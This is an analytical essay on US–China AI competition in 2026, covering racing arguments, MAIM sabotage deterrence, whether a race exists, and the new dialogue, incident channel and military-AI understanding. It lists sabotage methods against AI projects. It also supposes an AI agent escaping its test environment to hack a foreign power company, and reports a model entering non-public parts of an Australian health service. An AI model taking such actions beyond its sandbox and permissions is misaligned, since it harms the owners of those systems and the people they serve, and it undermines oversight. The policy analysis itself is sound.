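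### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from two assumptions that supporters of racing make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive.

The most immediate danger of a race is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leading state's data centres or chip factories before it could finish building superintelligence. The leader could avoid this if its rivals had not noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to work in secret, but the construction, power use and movements of researchers would probably give it away. Rivals might also hold off because they thought they could still win, but that would require a close race, which leaves no time for safety. Spies could erase the lead by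 stealing the technology, but stopping them would give the rival more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. An AI system could overwhelm every other country only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and such fast growth would leave its makers the least time to learn how to control it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so a US project meant to protect democracy could make a coup much easier.

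This argument follows from the racers' own assumptions, so they cannot easily dismiss it. But it is less persuasive to a government that expects only ordinary military and economic gains from AI. Such a government has less reason to race, but also less reason to think that racing would be a disaster.

Aschenbrenner's point about cheating is harder to answer. Katzke and Futerman reply that in a stag hunt a state needs only enough confidence that its rival will cooperate, not certainty, so inspections can be imperfect. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to recognise, because it would need enormous data centres and would be largely separate from the rest of the economy.

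Events since 2024 have weakened the second part of that reply. The largest data centres belong to companies that serve millions of customers and train their next models with the same kinds of chips. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not which kind of work is going on inside. Inspectors could find out, but states rarely allow inspections, for reasons explained in research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman themselves draw on. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its word without exposing the state's other secrets. Keeping military AI out of the buildings that inspectors visit would help, and so would checking only the largest training runs.

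Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider another objection, that a state should race if its rival is going to race anyway. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race. They argue that in practice this is never certain, and that a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. The state can also offer its rival agreements or threaten it with penalties. This reply is stronger before a race than during one, when a state's restraint may no longer change anything.

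### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, writing with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, expects rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that has deterred nuclear war. A state that tried to build superintelligence alone would have to assume that others would disable the project because they feared what its owner would do or feared that the owner would lose control.

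The methods range from mild to drastic:

1. Spying on a developer's staff and messages.
2. Secretly spoiling a training run, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply by computer.
4. Bombing the data centre or its power station.
5. Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Protecting a project would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that satellites could see its desert compound, many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and Beijing would act before it succeeded. They recommend that states agree in advance on what would provoke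 an attack, put large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that AI lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. Everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened, but progress towards superintelligence might have no obvious moment at which a rival should act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also notes that deterrence by sabotage assumes outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time.

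In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a red line can deter even if it is vague. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. They also propose a fairly specific line, the point at which large numbers of AI systems do research on their successors without human help. Some critics think such research could produce superintelligence within weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years.

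Evidence from Anthropic in 2026 suggests that even that line would be hard to use. METR's researchers worked inside the company with its permission but still could not say precisely how much faster its models were improving. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. If AI takes over research gradually, a rival might attack on a false alarm, or wait for a clearer sign until it was too late.

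Researchers at RAND also argued that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that halts its project voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja defend a more modest effect than preventing a race. They say threats still slow a determined state down, by making it spend money on protection, and steer it towards less alarming methods.

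Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage can only delay AI development. Better training methods would survive the destruction of data centres, and as those methods improve, developers will need fewer chips in one place. The delay could be valuable for safety research or negotiation. But if developers learned to defend against hackers, rivals could sabotage them only with missiles, and an attack on the wrong building could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger of escalation comes from superintelligence itself and would exist without their proposal. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage anyway, but publicly preparing for it could make states quicker to use it.

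Two other proposals are meant to reduce the fear itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, attribute an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threatening preventive war.

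### Whether a race exists

All these positions assume that states are racing or soon will be. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, disagree, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that a leader cannot keep its discoveries to itself. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model four months later. An American sprint may therefore speed up China's progress instead of widening the gap. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have stayed limited to a few countries or companies for decades, but these depend on factories and practical experience that are much harder to copy.

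Anthropic also warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, though the company uses the word and wants the United States well ahead. But states can race without a finish line, even though the lack of one is a good reason not to. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons for decades, and neither could have said what winning would look like.

Others think the United States is largely racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was racing to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. It names DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions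 who talk about AGI. Chinese companies compete this way partly because they cannot match American spending on chips.

The most telling fact in the Brookings article is that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government racing to AGI would be unlikely to turn away good chips while its developers were short of them.

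American officials have acted on the idea of a race. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and declared the country to be "in a race to achieve global dominance". According to Arbel and Tokson, the idea was central to the administration's loosening of AI rules, which began when President Trump cancelled the 2023 safety reporting requirements. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. This is racing in the strict sense because he accepts a known danger for the sake of speed.

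But the same government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, which it would not have done if it valued speed above all else.

China's leaders also treat AI as a contest between great powers, and the minister of state security has listed that contest among the main threats to the country. Mythos increased this fear. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared Mythos to a Gatling gun and said China was still sharpening swords. Since then, officials have tightened their oversight of AI exports and, reportedly, of researchers' travel. These measures respond to a rival, but they mostly protect what China already has, and some may slow its laboratories.

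In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to three signs that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and developers published many leading models. By December 2026 these signs had weakened. China was reportedly planning a $295 billion network of data centres, though largely for ordinary use. Researchers were less free to travel. Developers were still publishing leading models, but MiniMax and Moonshot had held back some hacking abilities.

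On this evidence, both governments are in a security dilemma over AI, and parts of the American government are racing. The evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI is weak. The fastest competition is still between companies, which would compete for customers and investors even if the two governments were on good terms. A secret Chinese programme could change this assessment, but nobody has produced public evidence of one.

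### How a false belief can start a race

A race can begin even if neither side wanted one. Suppose that, in the stag hunt above, both governments put the risk of losing control at 40 percent. Each then holds back as long as it is at least 67 percent sure that the other will too. At first both are 80 percent sure, so neither races. Then American analysts misread a Chinese data centre as a secret superintelligence project, Washington's confidence falls to 60 percent, and it starts a crash programme. Beijing sees the programme, correctly concludes that the United States is racing, and starts racing too, which gives the analysts real evidence for their mistaken report.

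Arbel and Tokson call a belief that makes itself true in this way a "hyperstition". It is harder to correct than an ordinary mistake, because once China has responded, later evidence supports the original claim. Arguing that China began racing only in reply to the United States means relying on the order of events, which may be secret. The Allies were also wrong about the German bomb during the war, but Germany did not revive its project in response, and the Allies learned the truth when their troops reached the laboratories.

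States can easily misjudge a rival's AI programme because much of the evidence is ambiguous. The same data centre can run a chatbot or train a military model, and a Chinese plan for general-purpose AI can be translated into English as a plan for AGI. People on each side also benefit from the alarming interpretation. American companies have cited the Chinese threat when opposing regulation, and laboratory heads in China can cite the American lead when asking for money. Once officials believe they are in a race, they make their own projects more secret, so the rival has to guess more and is likely to assume the worst.

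More openness would help, but it matters what the two sides reveal. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that learn each other's capabilities take more risks. Evidence that a rival is keeping an agreement is different, because it shows what the rival is choosing to do rather than how close behind it is. If the race is a stag hunt, convincing evidence that the other side is holding back makes holding back the better choice. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still gain by racing alone, so an agreement would also need penalties larger than anything a cheat could hope to win.

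## When rival states cooperate: the United States and China in 2026

The United States and China have no agreement that would punish either for racing ahead. But in the autumn of 2026 they reached two smaller understandings about AI, neither of which limits what either country may build. In September their leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November, according to the American side, they agreed that people must take part in major military decisions.

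### Four conditions for cooperation

Rival states are most likely to cooperate when four conditions hold:

1. Both fear the same danger.
2. Cooperating does not change which of them is ahead.
3. Each can check whether the other keeps its word, or would lose little if it did not.
4. Each leader can defend the agreement at home.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Washington and Moscow, and the following June they agreed to set up a direct line between them. The line helped both equally, and each could use it without trusting the other.

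In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from a distance. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty did not ban them. Both countries continued to develop new weapons through underground tests.

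The second condition concerns what political scientists call relative gains. A state may turn down a deal that benefits both sides if its rival would benefit more, because the rival could use the difference against it. The fourth condition has stopped agreements that negotiators had already finished. President Carter signed a treaty in 1979 to limit long-range nuclear weapons, but asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

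### Beijing, May

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as a "setting up the table" meeting with no major agreement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds this remarkable, given how fast the technology was advancing and how many incidents it was causing.

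Mythos helped to end the gap. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, White House officials acknowledged that models like it had made a "channel of communication" with China essential to avoid conflicts over their use, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. China had already proposed talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and its own vice finance minister, Liao Min. Observers expected little from the talks, partly because neither ministry specialises in AI.

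Trump discussed AI guardrails with Xi at the summit and spoke about the conversation to Fox News afterwards, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The White House had not yet confirmed the agreement.

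Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, and that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. But Quartz (2026) reported that in July the two governments still had not decided who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. China wanted technical rather than political discussions.

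The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This was convenient because the trade negotiators already met regularly, but it also put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, so a trade dispute could delay talks on both.

### Washington, September

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)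 gives the Chinese one.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
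| The channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American and Chinese accounts are nearly the same apart from the name they use for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. Since the US government now applies its new term to AI in general, the two sides probably mean the same thing. The difference may have been useful, because Trump could tell Americans that Xi had adopted his term while Chinese officials kept using their own.

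Neither version includes Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. The governments agreed to exchange views and send warnings, but did not settle what either would do about the risks they discussed.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

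### What the incident channel could do

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment at an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American computers but cannot tell whether it is a failed test or an attack by the National Security Agency. Their government might retaliate if it guesses wrong. The Center for International Security and Strategy, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that rivals could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

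A milder incident has already occurred. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China might have been more suspicious.

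A quick warning would help in such a case, but a government that had attacked deliberately could also call it an accident. Beijing has particular reason to doubt an American warning if, as reported, the National Security Agency has been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A useful warning would therefore include details the other side could check, such as which computers the agent had used and how to block it.

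Sending those details gives a rival useful information about what the model can do and how its developer lost control of it. A government also cannot report an incident until one of its own companies tells it, and the company may take weeks to notice.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. Their officers therefore had a fairly clear idea of what to report.

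The AI channel has no such list, at least in public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack. The governments could start with a short list of incidents, such as an AI agent entering a foreign network without permission or the theft of a model that is good at hacking.

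The government being warned also has to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September agreement makes it easier to send a warning, but in a crisis Beijing might again choose to show its anger by not responding.

### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had described what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary in September had not mentioned either subject.

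The main news about AI came after the meeting, when Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin unless a human was involved.

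These promises differ in scope. A rule about *any* military decision would cover a ship's defensive guns, which can already fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. If the rule covered only *major* operations, it might exempt both those guns and a swarm of drones that chose its own targets after a general had approved the attack. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a person approves every target or only that someone watches a screen and can stop the system.

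Neither of Xinhua's official accounts of the meeting mentions military decisions. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". In Xinhua's longer account in Chinese, Trump names super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. That account also reports that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", the term they now use for the relationship.

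Governments often leave things out of such accounts, so the omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. But after Lima in 2024, both governments published the understanding on nuclear weapons. If Xi accepted a broader promise in Shenzhen, Beijing chose not to publicise it. Until it does, the understanding depends on the word of one American official. Udinmwen (2026) also points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

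It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue took place in November as planned. By the 17th the governments had not announced a separate date. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have replaced a meeting between officials. Neither the Chinese accounts of the summit nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

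### What else happened at the same time

The American controls on chips began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department started requiring licences for exports to China of chips above certain performance levels and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover those too.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, by then Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

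On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted China's access further. Its new measures also covered data centres in other countries that rent out computing power to Chinese customers. Renting had been an obvious way around the earlier rules, since a company in Beijing could train a model on chips that never entered China.

The summit went ahead despite the new restrictions and did not lift them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and briefly hugging while their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Both governments seem to have decided they could talk about accidents without settling who gets which chips.

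China has ordered few H200s. Bessent attributed this to its efforts to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind" in doing so. Beijing's limits on imports probably matter more than any lack of demand. They also leave Washington with less to offer, because if Beijing is turning away chips it is already allowed to buy, a promise of slightly better ones would not persuade it to accept limits on AI.

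In the same interview Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them in cyberattacks. He described the American laboratories' lead as the best defence. However, anyone can run the many Chinese models that have open weights, so an attack with a Chinese model is not evidence that the Chinese government was behind it.

Trump was doubtful about going further. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Berkowitz, he has also said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China.

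### China's multilateral course

Alongside its talks with Washington, Beijing promotes international AI institutions in which the United States would have less influence. On 17 July, Xi gave a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, aimed mainly at poorer countries. China also formed AI partnerships at the conference with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

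Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, at the same event a year earlier. Chinese officials said it was meant to promote joint innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and coordinate national rules and technical standards. As Li's government described it, the organisation would encourage cooperation but would not inspect data centres or tell any country to stop training a model.

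Such an organisation clearly appeals to governments that cannot afford their own frontier models, because it offers technology and training with few conditions. China would benefit too, since countries that adopt Chinese models and technical standards are likely to buy Chinese cloud services later and may support Beijing when international bodies write rules for AI.

The United States objects to the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. A body in Shanghai could also duplicate the work of the scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. It could compete with them for attention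 even though China insists that it wants the UN at the centre.

Chinese officials present the talks with Washington as part of global AI governance. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for the UN to play the central role in AI governance and in the same answer welcomed further dialogue with the United States (Xinhua's Japanese service). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further on 23 October, proposing that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*, 2026). Kratsios had ruled out something very close to this a month earlier.

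The disagreement makes the bilateral talks narrower than China would like, but they can still be useful, because two countries are enough to exchange warnings about a runaway agent. The Shanghai organisation, however, could not restrain the leading American developers unless the United States joined, and Kratsios's remarks make that very unlikely.

### Which conditions the two countries met

The table compares the two understandings of 2026 with a limit on AI development, which the governments did not agree.

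| Condition | Incident channel | People involved in major military decisions | Limits on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger both fear | Yes, a misread accident | Yes, a war that neither leader chose | Partly |
| No change in who is ahead | Yes | Yes, while the promise is vague | No |
| A way to check | Hardly needed | None, but both have other reasons to comply | Would require inspections |
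| Leaders can sell it at home | Yes | Yes, though Beijing has not published it | Not in Washington |

The incident channel did best because it requires little of either government, and neither has to give up chips or models. If China never sends a warning, the United States is no worse off and can still send its own. Xi gets a visible sign that Washington treats China as an equal, and Trump can present the channel as protection for Americans.

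The military promise is much harder to check. A drone that requires an operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. So inspectors would be of little help if the two sides doubted each other.

Both governments have their own reasons to keep people in charge of military AI. In June, Trump signed a memorandum that requires military AI systems in use to be "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability, according to the White House. The Chinese Communist Party is just as wary of weapons that might not obey it. Each leader could therefore promise the other something he already wanted to do. Bessent came close to acknowledging this when he said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

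The promise could be hard to keep in a war. If automatic weapons react much faster than people, the side that keeps a human in every decision may lose, and both armies know this. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons suggests that American commanders do not want anyone else to rule them out. A vague agreement lets both countries put off the problem for now.

Limits on development fail mainly because any limit favours one side. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and the two governments agree on a ceiling at the present American level. Chinese developers would reach it in about six months, erasing the American lead, so Washington would reject the ceiling. Suppose instead that both countries halve their pace. The gap in capability would stay the same, but China would need a year to reach today's American level, so Beijing would have good reason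 to reject the slowdown.

The governments could in principle combine a ceiling with compensation for the United States, or a slowdown with better chips for China. They would still need to inspect data centres that also hold commercial and military secrets. Trump would also have to defend an agreement to slow down after saying that what matters is beating China.

The two states could take intermediate steps between sending warnings and limiting development. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder this. Methods for testing models are a natural candidate, but some are safer to share than others. A test of whether a model obeys its instructions reveals little, while a realistic hacking test may show a rival which kinds of system the testers know how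 to break into.

### The part that hacking models played

Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times think Washington asked for the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after the 28 partnerships. But Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, two months before China announced those partnerships. Anthropic's launch of Mythos in April fits the dates better, and White House officials named Mythos as a reason for a channel.

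Better overall relations may explain part of the change. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and their officials were already negotiating over tariffs, drugs and farm goods. AI might have joined that agenda even without Mythos. But AI had posed theoretical dangers for years, and the official dialogue had lapsed anyway. Mythos could find unknown flaws in ordinary software, which gave both governments a problem they might face within months.

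The two countries partly shared this problem, since criminals with such a model could attack banks and power stations in either. China Daily quotes an analyst named Teng, who would limit cooperation to areas of shared risk such as AI-enabled cybercrime, attacks by non-state actors, crisis communication and model testing. His list is close to Bessent's. He calls such cooperation "responsible self-protection", not a concession.

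Each government also wants to use the same models as weapons. Neither has offered to stop using AI to break into the other's networks. The incident channel would not require them to stop, and an intelligence service would be unlikely to use it to report its own successful operations.

Even keeping such models from criminals would affect the two countries unequally. China has built much of its influence abroad on open-weight models, while the leading American models are closed. A strict rule against spreading powerful models would therefore hurt Chinese companies far more than American ones, which may be why Bessent's original aim does not appear in the September texts. MiniMax and Moonshot have since begun to withhold hacking abilities from their public models, so such a rule would now do China less harm.

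Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent's comments suggest that tariffs will take up much of the meeting. A list of the incidents each side must report would be the easiest addition on AI, since it would need no inspections and would not affect the American lead.
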